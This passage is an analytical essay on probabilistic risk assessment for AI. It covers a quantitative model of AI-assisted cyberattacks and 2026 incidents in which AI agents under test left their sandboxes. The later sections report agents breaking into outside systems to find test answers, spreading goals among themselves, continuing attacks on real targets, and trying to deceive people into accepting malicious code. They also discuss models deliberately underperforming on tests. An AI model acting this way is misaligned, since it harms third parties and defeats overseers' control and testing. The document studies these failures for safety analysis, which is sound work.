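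Goerlandt and Reniers support the basic idea of rating evidence. In their own scheme, they rate each kind of evidence without combining the ratings. They admit that decision-makers may find this harder to use, but separate ratings show a manager whether the problem is missing data, which tests could supply, or disagreement among experts.

### Does the rating answer Leveson?

By these criteria, the knowledge behind most probabilities for design and organizational hazards would be weak. Nobody has reliable data or an accurate model for predicting whether a particular manager will cancel the valve tests at the tank. Aven's method would therefore attach a clear warning to any probability for such a hazard, which is much of what Leveson wants. But if nearly all these hazards get the same warning, the warning doesn't help anyone choose between them.

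A warning that the knowledge behind a probability is weak also doesn't correct the probability. Such a warning would have been reasonable for the Boeing 787 battery estimate, because the technology was new, but it would not have shown that the estimate was far too low. Regulators would still have had to decide whether to let the aircraft fly.

Analysts can also give a strong rating when they shouldn't. Agreement among experts raises the rating, but experts in one organization can share the same mistake. Before the first flight after *Columbia*, NASA's shuttle managers could sincerely have claimed under the fourth criterion that they understood foam loss well, but they would have been wrong.

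The rating therefore brings back an unquantified judgment, and Flage and Aven acknowledge that its categories depend on the case and the analyst. This judgment is easier to challenge than the word "improbable" in the Black Hawk assessment, because the analyst has to give reasons for it under four headings. It is harder to check against experience than a probability, but researchers could test it indirectly by seeing whether probabilities with strong ratings are better calibrated than those with weak ones.

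Wilson and colleagues caution that a weak rating doesn't mean the analyst did poor work. A careful assessment of a hazard with little data may be better work than a careless assessment of one with plenty. If managers treat a weak rating as the analyst's failure, analysts will have a reason to avoid giving one.

The rating is most promising when used with STPA, as Bjerga and colleagues' conclusion would allow. In the tank example, the analyst uses STPA to identify the assumption that the lamp shows the valve's position. An assumption deviation check then shows that the rupture rate rises sharply if this assumption is wrong. If nobody has inspected the wiring, the knowledge is weak and the assumption is critical. The analyst can then see that the wiring should be inspected, even without a precise probability.

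This combination still misses any assumption that nobody writes down. For such surprises, Aven relies on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after a disturbance. Backup equipment can provide some resilience even if nobody predicts the event that makes it necessary. But a plant can't have backups for everything, and Aven thinks choosing where to put them again requires at least crude judgments of likelihood.

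## A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattack

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, manage its dangers mostly by testing models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. If a model scores above a threshold at something dangerous, such as hacking, they add safeguards. Researchers at SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, objected that such a score measures what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards are enough.

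Two papers published in December 2025 offer an alternative that borrows from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives a method for estimating expected annual harm from benchmark scores. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to attackers who use AI to break into computer systems.

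The method comes straight from the PRA tradition. Murray and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick on the parts of a risk, the *Fault Tree Handbook* on breaking an event into its causes, and Apostolakis's 1990 paper on probability for the use of expert judgment. The advisors and reviewers they thank include Vicki Bier, an American risk analyst, and John McDermid, one of the researchers who had concluded that a PRA's total isn't accurate enough to compare with a safety target. (The thanks do not imply that either of them endorses the method.)

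The SaferAI researchers were responding to AI companies rather than to Leveson. The cyber report cites her *Engineering a Safer World* for the point that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop rigorous safety practices, but it does not address her case against PRA.

### From a test score to dollars per year

An analyst first chooses scenarios, each combining a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. The classifications in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues modeled nine, from phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. They favored attacks that had been common and included only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

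Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 6% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual harm is 100 × 20 × 0.06 × $200,000 = $24 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected harm is multiplied by 1.5⁴, or about five.

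The probability of success covers several stages that the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. The catalog's 14 categories include gaining access to a system and doing the final damage. An attack succeeds only if every stage in its model succeeds, so the stages combine like causes under an AND gate.

Attackers who are good at one stage are usually good at the next, so treating the stages as independent would give the wrong answer. The experts therefore estimate the probability of each stage given success at the one before. As an illustration, suppose half the groups are skilled and get through any stage 90% of the time, while the other half get through 10% of the time. For an attack with three stages:

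- The true chance of success is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2, or 36.5%.
- Treating the stages as independent gives 0.5³, or 12.5%.
- Conditioning each stage on the previous one gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 33.6%.

The remaining error grows with the number of stages. With ten stages, conditioning on the previous stage alone gives 8.4%, less than half the true 17.4%. An expert can avoid the error by taking the question to mean that the attack has already passed every earlier stage, which is probably what the researchers intended.

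The analysts first use incident records and other published data to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to estimate, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a wrong number is easier to notice than a missing scenario.

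The cyber researchers next linked the factors to AI capabilities using two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that reward people for finding them. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and picked five. For each factor, they asked what its value would be if a given task were the hardest an AI could reliably do and attackers had full use of that AI.

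Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to answer. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then answered again. Each scenario required 50 estimates per expert in each round, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors, so the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

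A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, connects these estimates. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. Taking every value in a run from the same expert keeps that person's assumptions together, which partly answers O'Hagan's point that an average of several experts represents nobody's belief. But every expert counts equally, whereas Cooke's method would have given more weight to those who did well on test questions.

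The result is a probability distribution for annual harm, and its mean can depend heavily on a few high estimates. If eight experts think AI doubles the harm and a ninth thinks AI multiplies it by 100, the mean multiplier is (8 × 2 + 100)/9, or about 13. In the ransomware model, more than three quarters of the simulated values based on the human experts' estimates were below the mean.

### Seven increases and two decreases

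Murray and colleagues estimated that expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Their estimates of harm were higher still for an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks.

The researchers also measured each factor's contribution by comparing the logarithms of the increases, because the factors multiply. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the chance of success, harm rises eightfold, and this method attributes one third of the increase to the number of attackers and two thirds to the chance of success. No factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any.

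The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had already left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. The phishing result also has little support from the benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the language model had to estimate the effect on phishing from hacking scores.

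The two decreases, in government espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, may be partly artifacts. The language model did give a reason for them, which was that AI tools at that level could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This matters because, in the distribution the researchers use for quantities such as damage, the mean is

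(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million. The mean is $2.35 million. If the language model then raises the most likely value to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the mean still falls by about half, to $1.15 million.

The language model's estimates can be compared directly with those of human experts in the ransomware scenario for small businesses. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, their product would be lower by a factor of 37. The actual difference in the estimated increase in total harm could exceed a factor of ten. Nobody knows whether the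 experts were right, but if they were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low as well.

The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could do a harder task than from one that could do only easier tasks. That makes little sense, because the language model's instructions stated that the more capable AI could do the easier tasks too, and attackers could ignore the extra ability.

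The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check doesn't measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

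### What the analysts learned

The process reply predicts that such an exercise will be useful even if its totals are unreliable, and this one did expose a good deal. Murray and colleagues found that data on failed attacks are scarce, because attackers rarely publish them and victims often keep quiet. Figures for how often each stage succeeds, by type of attacker and target, are rare. Experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. (Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed one.)

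The models were less helpful in showing where to act. AI seemed to help attackers more at three stages than at the others: getting into a system, running their software there, and doing the final damage. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and some of that variation may come from the language model's narrow ranges. The researchers also calculated that the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. One purpose of the exercise was to show which uncertainty to reduce first, and this result gives little guidance.

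Some of these lessons did not require probabilities. Anyone who listed the stages of a phishing attack and looked for a matching benchmark would have noticed that none of the chosen benchmarks covered deception. Murray and colleagues write that building the scenarios is valuable before anyone quantifies them. Measuring the experts' disagreement and comparing the stages did require numbers. Similarly, all the teams in the benchmark exercise at the ammonia plant found the main hazards but needed likelihoods to rank them.

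At the Tooele incinerator, a PRA led the builders to add a vent. The cyber report describes no comparable change to a safeguard. Its researchers hope that defenders, AI companies and regulators will use such models. They recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, but think the results can help people set priorities. Using them this way is reasonable for the ransomware model the human experts worked on, but riskier for comparisons that depend on the language model.

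The clearest advantage of the numbers is that experience could prove them wrong. One ransomware model predicts that attacks that both lock and steal data will rise substantially once AI can do every BountyBench task. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. A prediction that AI will "significantly" help criminals would be much harder to refute. But AI and crime both change so quickly that a rise would be difficult to attribute to a particular level of AI capability.

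### Who should make the estimates?

Several of the same researchers helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a candid account of these problems that draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It isn't an independent review, because the writers include Murray and other SaferAI staff.

Workshop participants thought that good estimates require people who understand both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are rare. Even these experts struggle without data to calibrate their judgment. Skilled general forecasters might partly make up for the shortage, but it is unclear whether they can judge technical steps in a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that researchers rely on expert opinion partly because existing tests don't measure what a risk model needs. If so, better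 tests would improve the estimates more than better interviews would.

They have further doubts about language models as estimators. Having an AI system judge the danger of systems like itself is circular, especially if more capable systems come to recognize when people are evaluating them. There are few known answers to check the estimates against, and policymakers may not trust even accurate ones. Murray and colleagues attribute the language model's low ransomware estimates to doubt about whether success in hacking contests would carry over to real attacks, which many human experts might share. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model was playing down the danger of AI, which the low estimates do not show.

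The workshop report also cautions that adding stages to a model can make it look more accurate without making it so, because most current models ignore correlations between factors. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Participants preferred to build several simpler models and see whether they agree, at least on which safeguard would help most. Vesely and colleagues had similarly trusted PRA more for ranking risks than for estimating total risk.

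Participants also noted that a handful of scenarios gives only a lower bound on the total risk. If the modeled scenarios add up to $50 million a year and the estimates are sound, the total risk exceeds a limit of $20 million. But it could still exceed a limit of $100 million, and a company would need to rule that out before releasing a model.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

Analysts who use Bayesian networks often include a "leak", an extra probability that the event happens in some way the model doesn't cover. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If the modeled chance of a successful attack is 6% and the leak is 2%, the total is 1 − 0.94 × 0.98, or about 7.9%, nearly a third higher than the modeled chance. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

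The modelers also defend their preference for familiar attacks by arguing that entirely new ones probably account for a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This may be true, but it is a judgment about the likelihood of unlisted events, and they don't put a number on it. The hidden-judgment reply therefore applies to them, even though they are otherwise committed to quantification.

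*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty is more basic. The paper is about AI risk analysis in general and does not respond to Leveson or SaferAI. It argues that people must be able to describe possible events before they can assign probabilities to them. Doctors may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how serious it can be. With frontier AI, some of the worst events may be ones nobody has described, so there is nothing to assign a probability to.

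They illustrate this with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of events. If catastrophes happen once in 50 years on average and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. To use the model, an analyst needs some idea of how large the losses might be. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone has such an idea for an event nobody has imagined.

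This goes too far if it means that no probability is available. As with the shuttle margin, a person can bet on the total from all causes. Here, the bet would be on whether AI-assisted attacks will do more than $10 billion of damage next year. Carpenter and colleagues note that de Finetti did not accept the formal framework behind their argument.

Their argument is much stronger as a claim that such a probability would carry little information. After three years without a catastrophe of some broad kind, the calculation used for the shuttle's foam would give a one-in-five chance of one next year. That number mostly reflects the prior, and it doesn't help identify what to guard against.

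Carpenter and colleagues propose estimating more probabilities as the remedy. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the groups repeat the process. In each round, they imagine some events they had not imagined before. There is a precedent in American terrorism insurance, where a government program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

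This is a sensible way to lengthen the list, and pricing a far-fetched story may also calm people who worry about it too much. But a vivid story could raise an underwriter's estimate too far, since such estimates depend on which possibilities people notice, as in the experiment on why a car won't start. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart prevents writers from defending their own stories, but the underwriters still read the stories and could be swayed by them.

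Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) approach completeness differently in their adaptation of PRA for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's features, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge and access. They consider how competence and incompetence in each could cause harm, then trace paths forward from the features and backward from the possible harms. They rate likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact figures. This search can find hazards that the attacker-based scenarios leave out because nobody intends the harm. Murray and colleagues warn, however, that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

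### Attackers respond to defenses

In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies criticized the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. An attacker may well switch to a weaker target when defenders strengthen another, whereas a valve does not stick more often because engineers have strengthened the one next to it. The committee wanted the department's analysts to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the defenses and pursue their own goals.

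The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose attackers choose company A 80% of the time and company B 20% of the time, and half of the attacks on each company succeed. New defenses would cut the success rate at A to 10%. If the attackers' choices stay the same, the overall success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18%. If they notice the defenses and all switch to B, the overall rate stays at 50%, and the spending only shifts damage from A to B.

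A defender can still assign a probability to an attacker's choice. Singpurwalla treated bioterrorism as a case for degrees of belief, and a defender can also hold a degree of belief about which company a criminal will pick. But it's a mistake to reuse that probability after changing the defenses, so the defender needs a separate probability for each possible defense, or a model of what the attacker wants.

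Murray and colleagues recognize that attackers, defenders and police constantly adapt to one another. They left defenders' responses to AI out of these first models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although a method that works more often should attract more criminals. The models are therefore better suited to describing a threat than to one of their intended uses, choosing between defenses.

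Jackson and colleagues describe another Bayesian network that includes defensive measures. It still can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, because the arrows in a standard network can't form a loop. Analysts could instead simulate the two sides as separate decision-makers, or keep the simpler model and update it often.

### Hazards inside the AI company

All nine cyber models concern misuse by outsiders. None covers a design hazard, such as an AI agent that breaks out of a test without anyone directing it, or an organizational hazard, such as a manager who shortens testing to meet a release date. Leveson's objection is mainly about hazards like these, so the models barely test it. However, two of their assumptions do involve the developer.

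The model assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, which means that the company's safeguards always fail. Murray and colleagues defend this by pointing out that determined users can still get around the safeguards of leading models. The assumption is cautious, but it leaves out the effect of good or bad management. The researchers suggest multiplying the harm by the probability that an attacker gets access. If that probability were 20% after careful safety work and 60% after a rushed release, rushing would triple the expected harm. An analyst could estimate this effect with Paté-Cornell and Murphy's equation for management, actions and losses, but would still have to judge how likely a rushed release was.

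The other assumption is that the company's tests show what the AI can do. Testers may not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, or the AI may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues warn that either problem would make every risk model's estimate too low at once, and they expect the probability of misleading tests to matter more than any other number in the calculation. Suppose nine models each give an expected harm of $10 million a year, but there is a 10% chance that the tests were misleading and the true harm is five times as high. The expected total rises from $90 million to 0.9 × $90 million + 0.1 × $450 million = $126 million. Misleading tests would affect all nine estimates together, much as the same management decisions disabled several safeguards at Bhopal. Murray and colleagues leave this probability out of the network for now.

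Adding these two numbers would not be enough to extend the models to accidents inside a company. An accident in which the AI itself acts out of control has no comparable baseline from a world without AI. Jackson and colleagues add that analysts have no equivalent of the MITRE catalog for such events, so they would have to work out the stages themselves.

STPA could help with that. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the SaferAI papers, includes STPA and fault trees among the methods for building AI risk scenarios. An STPA of an AI company could examine who can stop a test, what information reaches that person and why the order to stop might come too late. To attach probabilities, analysts would need records of how often tests had understated a model's abilities or deadlines had cut tests short. They would also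 need to define events that someone could check, such as "the company releases a model before finishing its planned tests".

Touzet and colleagues do not want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. In all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, they found both fixed requirements that rule out certain events and estimates of the remaining risk. Apostolakis defended incomplete PRAs because such traditional requirements still protected nuclear plants. That defense is weaker for frontier AI, because developers do not understand the inner workings of their models well enough to give many firm guarantees.

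## The 2026 containment failures at AI laboratories and the risk ratings around them

In July 2026 OpenAI had a kind of accident that the cyber misuse models leave out. The company was testing how well its AI agents, models that use software tools to work through long tasks, could exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, soon reported that agents had also acted against real organizations in tests they ran.

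Nobody told the agents to attack outsiders, so these accidents resemble Leveson's design and organizational hazards much more than criminal misuse does. The organizations wrote their reports for the public and the affected companies, not in reply to Leveson.

### Three sets of tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model the company never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 separately sandboxed agents that used an unapproved message board between July 7 and July 13. He works at Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behavior with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and OpenAI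 connected the breach to its own agents on July 20, after a security alert on July 19.

Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

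The earliest of these incidents was from April, but in August Anthropic found a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The same contractor built the tests in which all four incidents occurred.

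AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive people into accepting malicious code, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the main contributing factors that the three organizations describe.

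| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behavior | Agents cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, and adopted one another's goals | One model continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real | An agent tried to deceive real people |
| Design hazard | Some tasks had no known solution, a shared service linked tests meant to be separate, and the main monitors were off | The tests had internet access, and the instructions set no limits on where to search | Internet access was open, and faulty instructions made some tasks seem unsolvable |
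| Organizational hazard | Staff saw warnings in May and June, but testing continued | The company and its contractor misunderstood each other, and nobody noticed for months | Staff did not revisit an old judgment that open access was acceptable |

The categories overlap, because the agents' persistence was a model behavior but the people who chose the test created the conditions for it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, so an analyst can't treat that tendency as a fixed failure rate, like a valve's.

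Anthropic's description of its incidents changed over the summer. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software around a model. In September it wrote that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of "misalignment of this severity", which puts more emphasis on the models. Both descriptions can be true, because the test should have been offline and the model should have stopped.

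The Anthropic incidents fit Leveson's first premise best. The internet connection worked, but neither company knew it was there. This is the same kind of mistake as trusting the indicator lamp at the pressure tank. OpenAI's case fits less clearly because its agents also exploited previously unknown software faults, which a traditional analyst could count as component failures.

OpenAI's organizational hazards are the best documented. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

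- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, who were using a message board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. The leaders in charge of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board.
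- On July 7, after repairs, the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

This account comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13. The period they examined therefore began after the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging the organization.

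OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. But these events, like the failed safeguards at Bhopal, were not independent. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks or reasoned for longer.

### Ten runs in 122

One hazard is easy to quantify from AISI's figures, in which 10 of 122 runs contained an unsanctioned action. An analyst who started by treating every possible rate of such runs as equally likely would now put the chance that the next run contains one at (10 + 1)/(122 + 2), or about 9%, using the same calculation as for the shuttle's foam. The analyst would be 95% confident that the underlying rate is between about 5% and 14%.

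The starting belief affects the result moderately. A more skeptical analyst might have expected one such run in 100 and given that opinion the weight of 100 runs. The result would then be (1 + 10)/(100 + 122), or about 5%.

A bigger problem is that 9% is an average over seven models. Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs. Applying the same rule to each model separately gives very different results.

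| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 5% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 2% |

The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used. If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of this, excluding them lowers the estimated chance that an agent starts such behavior on its own from 22% to (4 + 1)/(38 + 2), or 12.5%. The published summary lacks the detail needed to choose between these figures.

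The 9% also doesn't describe AISI's future tests. It comes from runs in which the agents had open internet access, no filters against hacking and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI has since begun tightening its network controls and adding live monitoring. In Aven's notation, the 9% is P(A | K), and much of K is no longer true. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere, which is right if "tell" means "measure". A Bayesian could still adjust the 9% for new conditions, but the adjustment would be a judgment about the controls, and the 122 runs contain little evidence about them.

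### The next misconfigured evaluation

A subjective Bayesian could assign a probability to the next evaluation at one of these laboratories being misconfigured so that agents have access they should not have. Such a misconfiguration is an organizational hazard as well as a design hazard, because someone has to make the mistake and others have to miss it. The event also meets de Finetti's requirement, since an engineer could settle a bet on it by inspecting the network.

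By Anthropic's published count, six of 141,006 runs led to known breaches, or about one in 23,500. The rate of misconfiguration may be different, because a misconfigured test can pass without a breach if the model never looks outside the test environment. One misconfiguration also affects every run that uses the same environment, as happened when four of the six runs breached the same organization. The analyst therefore needs the number of environments, which no laboratory is known to have published.

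A Bayesian can assign probabilities to the possible values of the missing number. Suppose, for illustration, that four of Anthropic's environments were faulty and that the company had used 40, 400 or 4,000 in total. The table gives the chance that the next one is faulty under two priors, both meant to express ignorance. The first makes every fault rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The second spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so a rate between 0.1% and 1% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%.

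| Environments used | Even spread from 0 to 100% | Even spread over orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12% | 10% |
| 400 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The choice of prior matters a good deal here only because the number of environments is unknown. An analyst who thinks the three totals equally likely beforehand gets 11% with the first prior and 3.6% with the second. The first prior leads the analyst to expect many faults, so finding only four is a strong reason to think there were only 40 environments. With the second prior, four faults are equally likely whatever the total, so the analyst learns nothing about the total from finding four.

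A single misunderstanding with the contractor may have caused all four faults, in which case they count as one mistake. The relevant series may then be contractors instead of environments. If Anthropic had used five contractors and had one such misunderstanding, a uniform prior would put the chance of another with a new contractor at (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%.

Laboratories also share outside testers, so their records are not independent. One tester's mistake can affect several laboratories at once. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes two testing organizations, including AISI, that found incidents with both companies' models. METR (2026) said in *Update on Security at METR* that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but METR did not say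 how many evaluations it had scanned.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic changed its containment and monitoring and introduced new rules for outside testers. An analyst might assign a 70% probability that such changes cut the chance of a misconfiguration by 90%, and a 30% probability that they have no effect. The analyst would then multiply the earlier figures by 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, which gives about 4% and 1.3%.

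The subjective Bayesian has an answer, as the availability reply promises, but the analyst supplied nearly everything in it except the four incidents. Another analyst's estimate could reasonably be ten times higher or lower, and it might take years of published audits for the two estimates to converge.

Such a number can still be good enough for a decision. Suppose checking an environment's network access costs $5,000 and an undetected fault causes $1 million of damage on average. A check that always finds the fault is worth its cost if the chance of a fault is above 0.5%, and both 1.3% and 4% are above that. But someone who is sure that the laboratory had used at least 400 environments, with only four faults, could skip the check, because the chance would be below 0.5% after allowing for the repairs.

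Leveson could reply that a company doesn't need this calculation to know it should check whether its test is really sealed. That reply is persuasive here because the check takes little effort. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk from its models. Its August 14 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. The documents for individual models show a similar change, from "very low" for Opus 5 in July to "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

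According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Risk Report covers the period up to July 15. Anthropic began searching for breaches on July 23, so the dates don't support the idea that the breaches caused the higher rating. The company could have had other reasons for it, such as more capable models or new test results.

An outsider can't tell from the words alone how much the company's belief changed. Suppose "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%. By Bayes' rule, the change would require evidence about ten times as likely if the catastrophe were coming as if it weren't, and a reader could ask what that evidence was. But if the boundary between the categories were at 1%, a move from 0.9% to 1.1% would also change the word and would require hardly any new evidence. The rating could also change because someone moved the boundary.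 The Black Hawk matrix has the same problem, and the hidden-judgment reply is right about it.

A bare number would solve only part of the problem. If Anthropic had moved from 0.1% to 1%, readers would know the size of the change but not the reason for it. They also could not check whether the estimates were well calibrated, because catastrophes are meant to be too rare for anyone to collect a record of them. A company could make its judgment easier to check by also giving probabilities for lesser events whose outcomes would be known fairly soon, such as "an agent in one of our tests gains unauthorized access to an outside system within six months".

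Access to the reasons for a rating may matter more than its format. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and base it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusions changed. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can test whether its argument is coherent, but they can't discover evidence that the company left out.

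Anthropic changed these terms in the same month. METR researchers can now use its internal systems much as employees do, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* adds that the access covers six METR staff. They can publish on risk levels, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can ask them to redact only information in predefined categories. Reviewers with that access could ask what changed between February and August even if the rating remains a word rather than a number.

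The hidden judgment in AISI's report had clearer consequences. For earlier models, staff had accepted the risk of open internet access in return for more realistic tests, and they did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. If they had written down that they would accept the risk only while fewer than 1 run in 1,000 led to unsanctioned action, a more capable model would have given them a reason to ask whether the rate was still that low. They might not have asked, and the actions in late July would have been a surprise anyway. But with a stated limit, people would at least have known which observations should make them reconsider.

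### What rules and safety cases ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate how likely and how severe systemic risks are, but they may give those estimates in words or in numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the code also calls for risk modeling by "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists have not agreed on what those methods are. A developer could therefore report a risk as "low" in good faith, and a regulator would have little basis for demanding more.

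This flexibility has a reasonable justification. Jackson and colleagues argue that traditional PRA assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings. Requiring a single number from every company might produce figures like the shuttle booster's 1 in 100,000. Requiring a band, such as "between 0.1% and 1% a year", would be a better compromise, because it would show what a company means by "low" and discourage false precision.

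Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that new safety practices at AI companies often do not align with established risk management and may undermine it. They cite Leveson among the writers on system safety engineering, and say that people have so far made little use of such work for frontier AI.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers prepare safety cases before training frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones that people can challenge. Some researchers also want to attach numerical confidence to those claims.

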